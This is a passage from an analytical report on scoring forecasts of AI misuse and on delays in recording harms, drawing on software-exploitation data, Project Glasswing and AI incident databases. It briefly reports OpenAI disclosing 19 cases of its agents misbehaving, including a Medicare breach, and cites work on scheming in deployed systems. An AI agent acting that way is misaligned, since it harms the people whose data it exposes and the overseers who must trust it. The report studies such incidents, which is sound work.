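The same assumption supplies F(s) for every date, so a judge can use the cut-off CRPS on a forecast that began as one number. But the score then depends on both the forecaster's probability and the assumed hazard. Under the Weibull model, the 20% forecast falls to 4.9% after three years without the event if the hazard is falling (shape 0.5), and to 13.3% if it is rising (shape 2). The forecaster, not the judge, should choose the shape, and it is enough to ask what probability they would give after three years without the event. An answer of 15% implies a shape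 of about 2.6, which means a steeply rising hazard.

A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard should also lower their estimate of it as time passes without the event. Someone who initially thinks the sceptic's 0.1 and the pessimist's 0.5 are equally likely should, after two years without the event, put only 31% on 0.5. Their average hazard drops from 0.30 to 0.22, even though both candidate hazards are constant, so the constant-hazard curve would fall too slowly for them. No curve accounts for news, such as the release of a much more capable model. When the question is which of two events will come first, such as a major attack or an international treaty, time in which neither happens can raise or lower the forecast.

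### Bounds and partial resolution

Even when a judge can't give a final score, they can sometimes limit what it will be. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for each calendar year, and the final penalty will be the negative logarithm of the probability for the year in which the attack comes. That probability is the chance of reaching the year without an attack, multiplied by the chance of an attack in that year once it begins. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each quiet year adds a penalty that no later event can remove. After two quiet years, the sceptic's final penalty will be at least 0.2 and the pessimist's at least 1.0. (These minimums hold for yearly probabilities but not for densities, which can exceed 1 and so reduce the penalty.)

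The minimums don't determine who will win. If the attack comes in the third year, the sceptic's final penalty is 2.55 and the pessimist's is 1.93.

A platform can partly resolve a question about a total before its deadline. If forecasters are predicting how many hospitals AI-enabled attacks will shut down by 2030 and the count has already reached six, the platform can close every answer below six. A prediction market could similarly pay out on the confirmed minimum as it rises. This works badly for harms whose full extent never becomes known, such as losses to fraud with cloned voices, because traders would have a reason to predict the confirmed minimum instead of the true total.

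### Scoring against other forecasters

Before the outcome is known, a judge can compare a forecast with other people's. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuing test of AI forecasters, did this for some of its questions, which came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Until one of these questions resolved, the score was the squared distance between the AI's forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. After that, the score used the real outcome instead of the crowd forecast.

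Scoring a forecast by its distance from the crowd's probability is a fair substitute for scoring it against the outcome if the crowd's probability is right. The expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where f is the forecast and p is the true probability. The second term is the same for every forecaster, so ranking them by distance from p ranks them by expected accuracy. Karger and colleagues argue that crowd forecasts approach the truth as the resolution date nears, but this is little help when that date is ten years away.

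Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the accuracy of ForecastBench entries with that of the crowd's market price on questions that had since resolved. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons. The price is therefore hard to beat, but a forecaster can get an excellent provisional score by copying it.

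Provisional scores based on a forecast's distance from the market penalise forecasters who know better than the market. On 57 resolved questions, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had a better Brier score than the market (0.083 against 0.100). The difference could be luck, but if it reflects skill, a provisional score would have counted the superforecasters' improvements on the market as errors until the market moved towards them.

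*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. A forecaster's best strategy is to look for the truth if they expect the other group to do so, but to make the same lazy guess if they expect one. The method therefore depends on forecasters believing that at least some of the others will try to find the truth.

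In an experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 participants to forecast matters such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. One group expected Brier scoring, another expected reciprocal scoring, in which their answers would be compared with those of superforecasters, and a control group knew that accuracy would earn nothing. Median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group (lower is better). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring but better than no scoring.

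These results show that people can respond to the incentive by making good short-term forecasts. They don't show that the method works over decades. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also points out that participants were predicting a separate expert panel, which is closer to what the paper calls proxy scoring than to two groups predicting each other.

Private information is a particular problem when forecasting AI misuse, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues respond that large teams will usually find such facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding one, the team misses it only 0.5% of the time. But OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach six weeks before the public heard of it, and outside forecasters could not have looked it up, however many there were.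 An employee in a reciprocal tournament that August would have scored best by ignoring what they knew.

Forecasts of what a panel will conclude can also be hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of its AI panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected to this interpretation in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, using a volcano as an example. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer that 100% of volcanologists will later say the volcano erupted, because that is the most likely result.

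Scoring by squared error would make 51% the best answer, but only if respondents understood this and expected the panel to be unanimous and correct. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should answer 17%. The institute has since changed its report to say that experts predicted a share of the panel.

The deeper objection is that a forecast can agree with the superforecasters and still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to resolve from a 2022 tournament. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. If forecasts were scored by squared distance from the superforecasters' figure, where lower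 is better, a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.23 and a forecast of 2% almost zero. Scored against the actual outcome, the 50% forecast gets 0.25 and the 2% forecast gets 0.96.

Group medians are still usually more accurate than individuals, by about one standard deviation in the same tournament. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* adds that luck affects outcomes, which makes them a noisy measure of skill, whereas forecasters can be compared with their peers immediately. For harms decades away, though, someone has to choose the peers, and a good short-term record may not identify the right ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not have settled whose estimates to use as the standard.

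## Delayed exploitation of software flaws, including those found by AI

Latency is easier to measure for software flaws than for most harms, because disclosure and exploitation both leave dated records. A newly disclosed flaw usually gets an entry, with a publication date, in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. If attackers later use the flaw, security companies often find and date evidence of its use. A flaw with such evidence is called a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV.

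The security company VulnCheck maintains a list of just over 5,000 known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), drawn from software makers' advisories, decoy computers and other public sources. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, covers the 495 flaws added in the first half of 2026. It also includes unlabelled counts for 884 flaws. These are almost certainly the 2025 counts, because they nearly reproduce the figure given elsewhere for flaws exploited by publication day in that year.

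| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | First half of 2026 | Share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exploited by publication day) | 116 | 23.4% | 29.0% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% | 9.0% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% | 25.8% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11.3% | 10.4% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% | 12.6% |

A judge who checked each of the 495 flaws 31 days after its publication would have missed 304 of them, or 61%. Waiting a full year would still have missed 148, or 30%. (The dates are those of the evidence, so part of each lag may be reporting delay.)

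These percentages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws never appear on the list. They also combine flaws published over many years, which matters a lot when the number of new flaws is rising fast.

### Cohort counts and period counts

A cohort count follows items that began in the same period, such as all the flaws published in one half-year. A period count covers everything observed in one period, whenever it began. VulnCheck's 495 is a period count, because it includes flaws published more than four years earlier.

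The two can differ even if attackers never change their behaviour. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of each year's flaws immediately and another 1% exactly two years later. The table compares a world where the number of new flaws per year is constant with one where it doubles every two years.

| | Constant volume | Volume doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published this year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
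| Flaws published two years ago | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Exploited this year, at once | 200 | 200 |
| Exploited this year, after two years | 200 | 100 |
| Median lag of this year's exploited flaws | One year | Zero |
| Exploited flaws divided by new flaws | 2.0% | 1.5% |

With constant volume, half the lags are zero and half are two years, so the median is the midpoint, one year. Whether volume is constant or growing, each flaw has the same 2% chance of exploitation, and half of that risk comes after a two-year lag. But when volume is growing, this year's quick cases come from a large cohort and its slow cases from a small, older one. An analyst with only the period count would wrongly conclude that attackers had become faster and flaws less dangerous.

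VulnCheck reports that the median lag fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and that the ratio of new KEVs to new CVEs fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. There were 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year.

### The fall from 120 to 80 days

Growth on this scale could explain the whole fall in the median. In a rough test, raising the 2025 counts for lags of up to 31 days by 45%, and leaving the counts for longer lags unchanged, lowers the median from 120 days to below 60 without any change in how attackers treat a given flaw.

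But that explanation also implies about 45% more exploitation within a month of publication, and VulnCheck did not find that increase. In its cohort count, roughly 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, against 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The figures for the earlier years presumably also cover half a year, since the 2025 counts include 336 such flaws for the whole year. Attackers therefore did not simply exploit the same share of a larger supply of flaws.

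The lag table shows that the median fell because more flaws were exploited 1 to 365 days after publication and fewer after two to four years. Compared with half of the 2025 total, the number with lags of 1 to 31 days nearly doubled, from 40 to 75, and the number with lags of 32 to 365 days rose from 114 to 156. The number with lags of two to four years fell from about 59 to 37, and the number exploited by publication day fell from 128 to 116.

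In an interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity offered two explanations: attackers may be moving faster, or defenders may be detecting attacks earlier. His instinct was that attackers were probably faster, but the median is consistent with either explanation. He also pointed out that the ratio of KEVs to CVEs is not a cohort analysis.

The growth effect could become much stronger, because the number of new flaws per month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). If attackers quickly exploit even a modest share of these flaws, the median lag in the next period count is likely to fall again, whether or not attackers have become faster.

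### Why young cohorts look fast

Grouping flaws by year of publication removes the growth effect but introduces another bias if the analyst keeps only the exploited ones. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) uses a dataset of 3,549 exploited flaws to argue that the time defenders have to react has collapsed. The median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025.

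The data end on 1 July 2026, when the oldest flaws from 2025 were 546 days old, so that cohort could not show a lag of 771 days, however slowly attackers worked. Any 2025 flaws first exploited in 2028 are missing from the median and will raise it once they are counted. This is surprisingly-early bias again, and the data's caveats do not mention it. In the earlier example, an analyst studying a one-year-old cohort would see only the flaws exploited at once and report a median of zero.

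The bias can't explain the whole decline. Even the youngest flaws from 2023 had been public for two and a half years, long enough for a lag of 771 days to appear in the data, yet their median lag was about five days. The lags for older flaws are also overstated because some catalogues didn't exist when attackers first exploited those flaws. Mayoral-Vilches doesn't attribute the decline to AI, since most of it happened before general-purpose hacking agents were in use.

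The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in survival analysis, handles cohorts of unequal age without discarding the unfinished cases. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters* is one study that takes this approach: *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies the estimator to the time that developers take to fix flaws in Linux, treating those still unfixed as right-censored. For exploitation, the estimated chance that a flaw is still unexploited at age t would be

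S(t) = ∏ (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

with one term for each age tₖ, up to t, at which any exploitation occurred. Here dₖ is the number of flaws first exploited at that age, and nₖ is the number that had reached it unexploited and were still under observation. A flaw published last month counts towards the estimate for the first month and then drops out, so it never counts as safe at ages it hasn't reached.

In the growing world above, an analyst might have 10,000 flaws old enough to show the two-year attacks and 20,000 new ones. At age zero, attackers exploited 300 of the 30,000. At age two, they exploited 100 of the 9,900 older flaws still unexploited. The estimated share never exploited is 0.99 × (1 − 100/9,900) = 0.98, which matches the true 2% risk. To do the same for real flaws, the analyst needs the publication date of every flaw, including those nobody has exploited.

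### Fourteen exploited flaws out of 1,061

VulnCheck's best-known result is about flaws found with the help of AI. Garrity combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a larger dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Of these 1,061 flaws, 14 (1.3%) were confirmed to have been exploited. The report describes this as close to the 1.4% rate for all flaws in the half-year, and concludes that AI-assisted discovery and advanced AI capabilities had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

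The 1.3% is a cohort count, the share of a fixed set of flaws that attackers had exploited. The 1.4% is a period count, all 495 new KEVs divided by the number of flaws published in the half-year. Many of those KEVs are years-old flaws, which can raise the 1.4% but not the 1.3%.

A fairer comparison would take all the flaws published in the first half of 2026 and ask how many of those attackers had exploited by the end of it. VulnCheck doesn't print this number, but its other figures limit the range:

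- The 1.4% ratio implies that about 35,400 flaws were published. This fits the 45,207 that Carrier Management (2026) reports for the US National Vulnerability Database from January to 27 July.
- At least roughly 200 of them had been exploited, since that many were exploited within 31 days of publication. That gives 0.6%.
- At most 347 had been exploited, which is the number of KEVs with a lag of a year or less. Some of those were published in 2025, so the resulting 1.0% is too high.

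The like-for-like rate for all flaws is therefore roughly 0.6% to 1.0%, and on these figures AI-found flaws were between 1.3 and 2.3 times as likely to have been exploited. But only 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws had been exploited, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate, about 0.7% to 2.2%, overlaps the range for all flaws. Fourteen would be a surprising excess if the true comparison rate is 0.6%, which implies about six exploited flaws among the 1,061, but unremarkable if it is 1.0%, which implies about ten.

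All of this depends on when the 1,061 flaws were published, and VulnCheck's report doesn't give the dates. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) places them in the first six months of 2026, but this could be when AI found them rather than when they were published. Garrity's Anthropic list can't be used to date most of them because it includes only 126 published flaws, so most of the 1,061 must come from the Berkeley data.

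Different publication dates would change the comparison in either direction. If most of the flaws were published in May and June, they had only weeks to be exploited, and the comparison rate should be near 0.6% or lower. If many dated from early 2025, they had more than a year. The 2025 counts suggest that nearly 1.2% of flaws are exploited within a year of publication, and 1.3% looks ordinary against that rate. The calculation removes the reason for thinking that AI-found flaws have been shown to be equally dangerous, but it doesn't establish that they are more dangerous.

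The dataset counts a flaw as AI-found only if someone has publicly credited AI with finding it, and Google says that public data undercount flaws found by AI. Researchers may look harder at a flaw's origins once attackers are using it, which would push the 1.3% up. If the comparison group includes many uncredited AI discoveries, any real difference between the groups will look smaller.

The evidence of exploitation is incomplete for both groups. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited flaws never show up in more than 0.02% of organisations, or one in 5,000. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* counts more than 18,000 exploited flaws in the company's own monitoring, over three times as many as VulnCheck lists, and warns that flaws with no observed activity may still have been exploited.

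### Project Glasswing

Much of the alarm VulnCheck was responding to came from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to a group of partners so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

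VulnCheck's report lists more than 23,000 findings, 126 published CVEs and one confirmed case of exploitation. The 23,000 should not be the denominator for an exploitation rate, because they were candidate findings, of which 1,726 had been confirmed as valid, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the dashboard as showing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects by 22 May. Maintainers had patched 97, and 88 had a public entry or advisory.

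A flaw can appear in VulnCheck's data as exploited only after someone has validated, reported, fixed and published it, attackers have used it, and somebody has noticed. One exploited flaw out of 126 published is 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02% to 4.3%. That range is compatible with Glasswing's flaws being much safer than average or several times as dangerous.

Many findings were also still confidential when the half-year ended. Anthropic's policy sets a 90-day deadline for disclosure, and in June VulnCheck counted 168 findings that would reach that deadline within 30 days. In a July report, Garrity criticised Anthropic for letting more than 150 deadlines pass and for never updating its public ledger, which still had its original 1,611 entries. That was a fair complaint about transparency. The missing disclosures also left less to observe, so a low count of exploited flaws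 was weaker evidence of low danger.

The ledger grew a few weeks later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that it had 2,736 entries, out of 26,153 findings. Of those entries, 202 were marked as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2,096 as reported but not yet confirmed as fixed.

Some evidence that Glasswing was overhyped doesn't depend on waiting for attacks. Among the flaws in the ledger with severity ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five supposedly confirmed flaws from Mythos, and his team accepted one. These are good reasons to discount claims about how serious the findings were. They bear less on Anthropic's warning about what attackers could do with such a model, because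 few attackers could have had one during most of the half-year.

### VulnCheck's cautions and the headlines

VulnCheck's report is more cautious than its most quoted sentence suggests. It notes that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with the growth in CVEs. In its chart of half-year cohorts, diagonal shading marks the parts that are incomplete because too little time has passed. The report calls its cohort results "still early analysis" and says that the risk is not imaginary. Its main mistake is comparing the 1.3% with the 1.4% without the same caution.

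The headlines mostly dropped the time limit:

| Outlet | Headline or claim | What happened to the caveat |
|---|---|---|
| CyberScoop | "the threat level has not changed" | The article says it is too soon to assume the trend will continue |
| The Next Web | "Almost none get exploited" | It comes near the end, after "It has not happened" |
| Infosecurity Magazine | "Just 1%" exploited | The article says "for now" |
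| The Decoder | "almost none of them get exploited" | The article misreads the 80-day median |

The most useful detail came from CyberScoop, which reported that none of the big AI bug-hunting projects ran for the whole half-year. Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI unveiled theirs in May. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) also made this point, but only in its closing paragraphs. Its headline is in the present tense, so it reads as a claim about such flaws in general, although the count covers only what had happened by July. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) is accurate, but a reader could take the 1% as a final figure.

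Of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, half now have their first confirmed exploitation within 80 days, but these flaws are only a percent or two of the total. Joos (2026), in The Decoder article *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, mistakenly applied the figure to all flaws. If half of all flaws were exploited that quickly, the first half of 2026 would have produced more than 17,000 known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) instead of 495.

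### The 30-day window in exploit prediction

Organisations can't fix every flaw at once, so many use forecasts to decide which to fix first. The most widely used is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that gives each published flaw a probability of exploitation. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), EPSS recalculates its scores daily, and each score covers only the next 30 days. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that the 2021 version instead predicted exploitation in the first 12 months after disclosure.

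A short window suits a security team deciding what to fix this week. It also lets EPSS's developers test their forecasts monthly instead of yearly. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) reports that the fifth version scored 0.633 on the company's measure of accuracy, against 0.514 for the fourth on the same data.

A 30-day score from the day a flaw is published covers only the next month, so a flaw with a low score may still be exploited later. In VulnCheck's table, 61% of the exploited flaws would have counted as a No if the window had run for a month from publication. EPSS recalculates its scores every day, so even a three-year-old flaw has a current one.

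*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) stretches the score to a year with the formula

P(365 days) = 1 − (1 − P(30 days))^(365/30)

Assuming a constant hazard, a 30-day score of 1% becomes 11.5% over a year. This overstates the annual risk if the hazard falls as a flaw ages.

### How "not exploited yet" becomes a wrong label

Models of this kind learn from past flaws that someone has labelled as exploited or not exploited. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expected Exploitability* that the "not exploited" label is often premature. Their model predicts whether someone will develop a working exploit, which is a lower bar than a real attack. When data collection ends, a flaw whose exploit will appear next month looks the same as one that will never have an exploit, and both go into the training data as negatives. The model then learns to predict no exploit for flaws like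 the first one.

A record of a working exploit is rarely wrong, but flaws with no such record often have a working exploit anyway. Because the errors are almost all omissions, more data of the same kind won't cancel them out, as it would if false records were equally common.

Suciu and colleagues' simplest remedy is to leave flaws disclosed in the past year out of the training data, giving exploits time to appear. Lehmann's filter for forecasting records is similar and has a similar drawback. The training data for a model built this way in mid-2026 would include none of the flaws disclosed since the large AI bug-hunting projects began. A year is also not always long enough for real attacks to appear, since 30% of VulnCheck's exploited flaws took longer than that to be exploited.

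They also tested a smaller penalty for disagreeing with a negative label, since the label may be wrong. Suppose the model gives a flaw a 90% chance of exploitation, but the label says "not exploited". The usual penalty is −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.3. If the analyst believes that 20% of truly exploitable flaws carry the wrong label, the corrected penalty is −ln(1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.3.

To test the correction, the researchers hid all evidence of exploits for one common type of web flaw. With the model's threshold set to catch 80% of exploitable flaws, the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 83% to 58%. Applying the correction to every negative label didn't help, but applying it only to the affected type of flaw raised the share to 75%. The correction therefore works best when the analyst knows where evidence is missing, which is hard to know for a new kind of misuse.

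Waiting for better labels risks letting information from after the event leak into the forecast. Once attackers exploit a flaw, people write about it, and a model that sees those reports will seem to have predicted the attack. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) set a decision time for each flaw, excluded any evidence dated later, and measured what share of the flaws exploited after that time appeared in a model's top 50. Mixing old and new flaws at random and allowing later evidence made the result look 8.5 times as good (4.4% against 0.5%). A sound test therefore needs to wait long enough to record delayed exploitation while excluding evidence dated after the forecast.

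### Is AI shortening the delay?

VulnCheck's 14 cases involve flaws that AI helped to find. They would not include cases in which attackers used AI to exploit flaws that people found. The strongest 2026 evidence of faster exploitation concerns that use of AI and comes from Google's Threat Intelligence Group.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, rose only from eight to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. The other flaws, which attackers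 exploited after disclosure, rose from about 2.5 to about seven a month.

One would expect that pattern if attackers had become quicker at turning a published fix or advisory into an attack. It is also consistent with the lag table, where exploitation between 1 and 31 days after publication ran at nearly twice its 2025 pace while exploitation by publication day declined. The two sources may count some of the same cases, but they use different criteria, so their similar results make a simple recording error less likely.

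Much of the increase could still come from the larger number of published flaws. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, about 0.25% of the roughly 57,000 published in that time. It counted 127 in 2025, about 0.26% of that year's total, which was around 49,000, based on VulnCheck's growth figures. On Google's data, then, attackers exploited many more flaws per month, but a given flaw was no more likely to be exploited. The increase is bad news for someone defending a hospital network whatever its cause, but it is weaker evidence that AI has made each flaw more dangerous.

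This comparison may be slightly unfair to the pessimist. According to Greig, Google's totals cover flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period. If so, the 2026 flaws had less time to be exploited than those of 2025, and their rate will rise as more of them are exploited. VulnCheck found that KEVs grew by only 10% while CVEs grew by 45%, perhaps partly because its KEV total includes old flaws, whose number can't grow because of a sudden wave of new ones. But its count of flaws exploited within 31 days was flat too, and Empirical Security also says that the number of exploited flaws has not kept pace with disclosures.

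Google's researchers, quoted by Greig, explain the increase by saying it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to analyse patches and advisories than to discover new flaws. The timing of the increase is consistent with this, but a count of exploited flaws can't show which tools the attackers used.

Individual cases provide more direct evidence. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) describes a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ that a researcher found with Claude's help and attackers later exploited. Both cases show that AI-found flaws can be dangerous soon after publication. They don't show that AI sped up the attacks, because a flaw in widely used software attracts attackers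 however it was found.

There is some reason to expect more exploitation of flaws found by AI. Google judged that 50% of the flaws AI had probably found would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. It attributes much of the difference to researchers using AI agents to search critical systems, and it calls the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

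SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Google had found the first confirmed zero-day exploit developed by criminals with AI. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but their mistakes probably got in the way, and Google alerted the software's maker, which issued a fix. This case is the clearest evidence of attackers using AI, and it is better evidence of what criminals can do with AI than most of the 495 flaws on VulnCheck's list. Yet a tally of successful attacks could leave it out, because the exploit may never have had a victim.

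## The delay between a harm and its record

A harm passes through several steps on its way to a record, and each leaves a different date behind. Most of these dates are public for the Medicare breach:

| Step | Date it leaves behind | Medicare breach | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Event time | 19 June 2026 | 0 |
| Discovery | Date of the alert or review | By 12 August | At most 54 |
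| Disclosure to the victim | Date of the notice | 10 September | 83 |
| Public disclosure and news reports | Publication date | From 23 September | 96 or more |
| Submission to a database | Submission date | Later still | |
| Database entry | Date an editor creates the record | Later still | |

OpenAI may not have documented the breach until 54 of the 96 days had passed. The company then took 29 days to tell the agency responsible, and the public heard 13 days after that. Faster disclosure could have cut up to 42 days from the delay, but shortening the first 54 would have required better monitoring of the agents.

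The steps don't always come in this order, because a journalist may discover a harm that the company never admits. Many harms also never reach a public database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters they have to pass through. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and pass that record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If each filter let through 80% of the harms that reached it, about 26% of all harms would reach the database.

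### Agent incidents that came to light months later

The Medicare breach was one of several OpenAI incidents that became public late. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A case first published on 16 October would have a reporting delay of 108 days if it happened on 30 June, or 168 days if it happened on 1 May.

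Sorting cases by publication date can lead to a different conclusion than sorting them by event date. Suppose OpenAI tightened its controls in July and a judge wanted to know whether this worked. By publication date, misbehaviour might seem to have got worse in the autumn, even though most of the cases happened before the change. Sorting by event date would correct this, but the judge still couldn't conclude that the controls had worked, because cases from August and September might not have come out yet.

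### How two databases collect, date and revise cases

Judges who want evidence beyond one company's disclosures often turn to public databases. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and human editors, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

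| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Clusters of articles from a news platform |
| Who classifies cases | Human editors | Large language models |
| Later articles about the same harm | Editors add them to the existing incident | They may become a separate entry after four days |
| Size by mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

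The AI Incident Database keeps the date of a harm separate from the dates of the articles about it. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can establish it, or the date the harm first occurred if it is continuing. If neither is available, editors can use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of the main source.

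These rules are sensible, but they affect how a judge should read the dates. If a hiring system discriminates from 2022 to 2026, it may appear as a single incident dated 2022. A judge who counts incidents by date would then miss the harm it did in a window from 2024 to 2026. An incident dated by its first news report will also seem to have had no reporting delay.

The OECD monitor starts from news coverage, so its timing probably follows that coverage more closely than the harm. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or a long magazine piece months later can look like a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one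 individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had fewer matches, 2 for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but it had the problem too. Only six of the 12 were individual cases. Three were reports of safety tests, and three combined many cases or described a general pattern.

Past totals can change in both databases. Editors of the AI Incident Database attach new reports to old incidents and add old harms they have only just heard about. They can also remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's figures for past years keep changing. A verdict based on a count therefore needs to include the date of the count as well as the period it covers.

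How quickly cases are recorded also depends on a small number of people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that seven submitter names accounted for 70% of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. One was "Anonymous", which may cover many people. If one or two regular contributors stopped for a few months, the count could fall without any change in the number of harms.

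### Measured delays

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between incident and report dates in the AI Incident Database. For self-driving cars, the gap averaged 170 days, but the paper's fitted curve implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) since 2021, the median gap was one day and the average was 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents were reported within four months.

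The difference is plausible, since a deepfake often spreads in public and journalists can write about it the same day. But both sets of figures may be too low. Some incidents have a delay near zero only because editors had to use the publication date as the incident date. The data also end in 2025, so a deepfake from that August could be included only if it had come to light within weeks, which introduces surprisingly-early bias into the measured delays themselves. Abraham and colleagues also discarded negative gaps and gaps of more than five years as invalid, although a harm can take that long to emerge.

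These figures don't cover the whole reporting delay, because they stop at the news report. The AI Incident Database also publishes a chart of reporting lag, but its *Apps and Summaries* defines lag as the time between an incident and the publication of its first report. There seems to be no published measurement of the full delay from incident to database entry. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, say only that reports can take days, weeks or months to reach a database. Someone could compute the full delay by comparing each incident's date with the date of the first weekly database snapshot that includes it.

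### Dates that belong to the catalogue

Security records show what can go wrong when a judge mistakes the date of a record for the date of a harm. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, combined several catalogues of exploited software flaws with other public evidence. For each flaw, they took the earliest date on which any source indicated exploitation, and then traced that date to its origin. They had dates for 3,756 flaws:

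| What the date records | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue listing the flaw | 2,401 | 64% |
| A first detection, usually by a decoy computer | 875 | 23% |
| A post on a Telegram channel | 343 | 9% |
| A copy of a catalogue listing | 87 | 2% |
| Other sightings | 50 | 1% |

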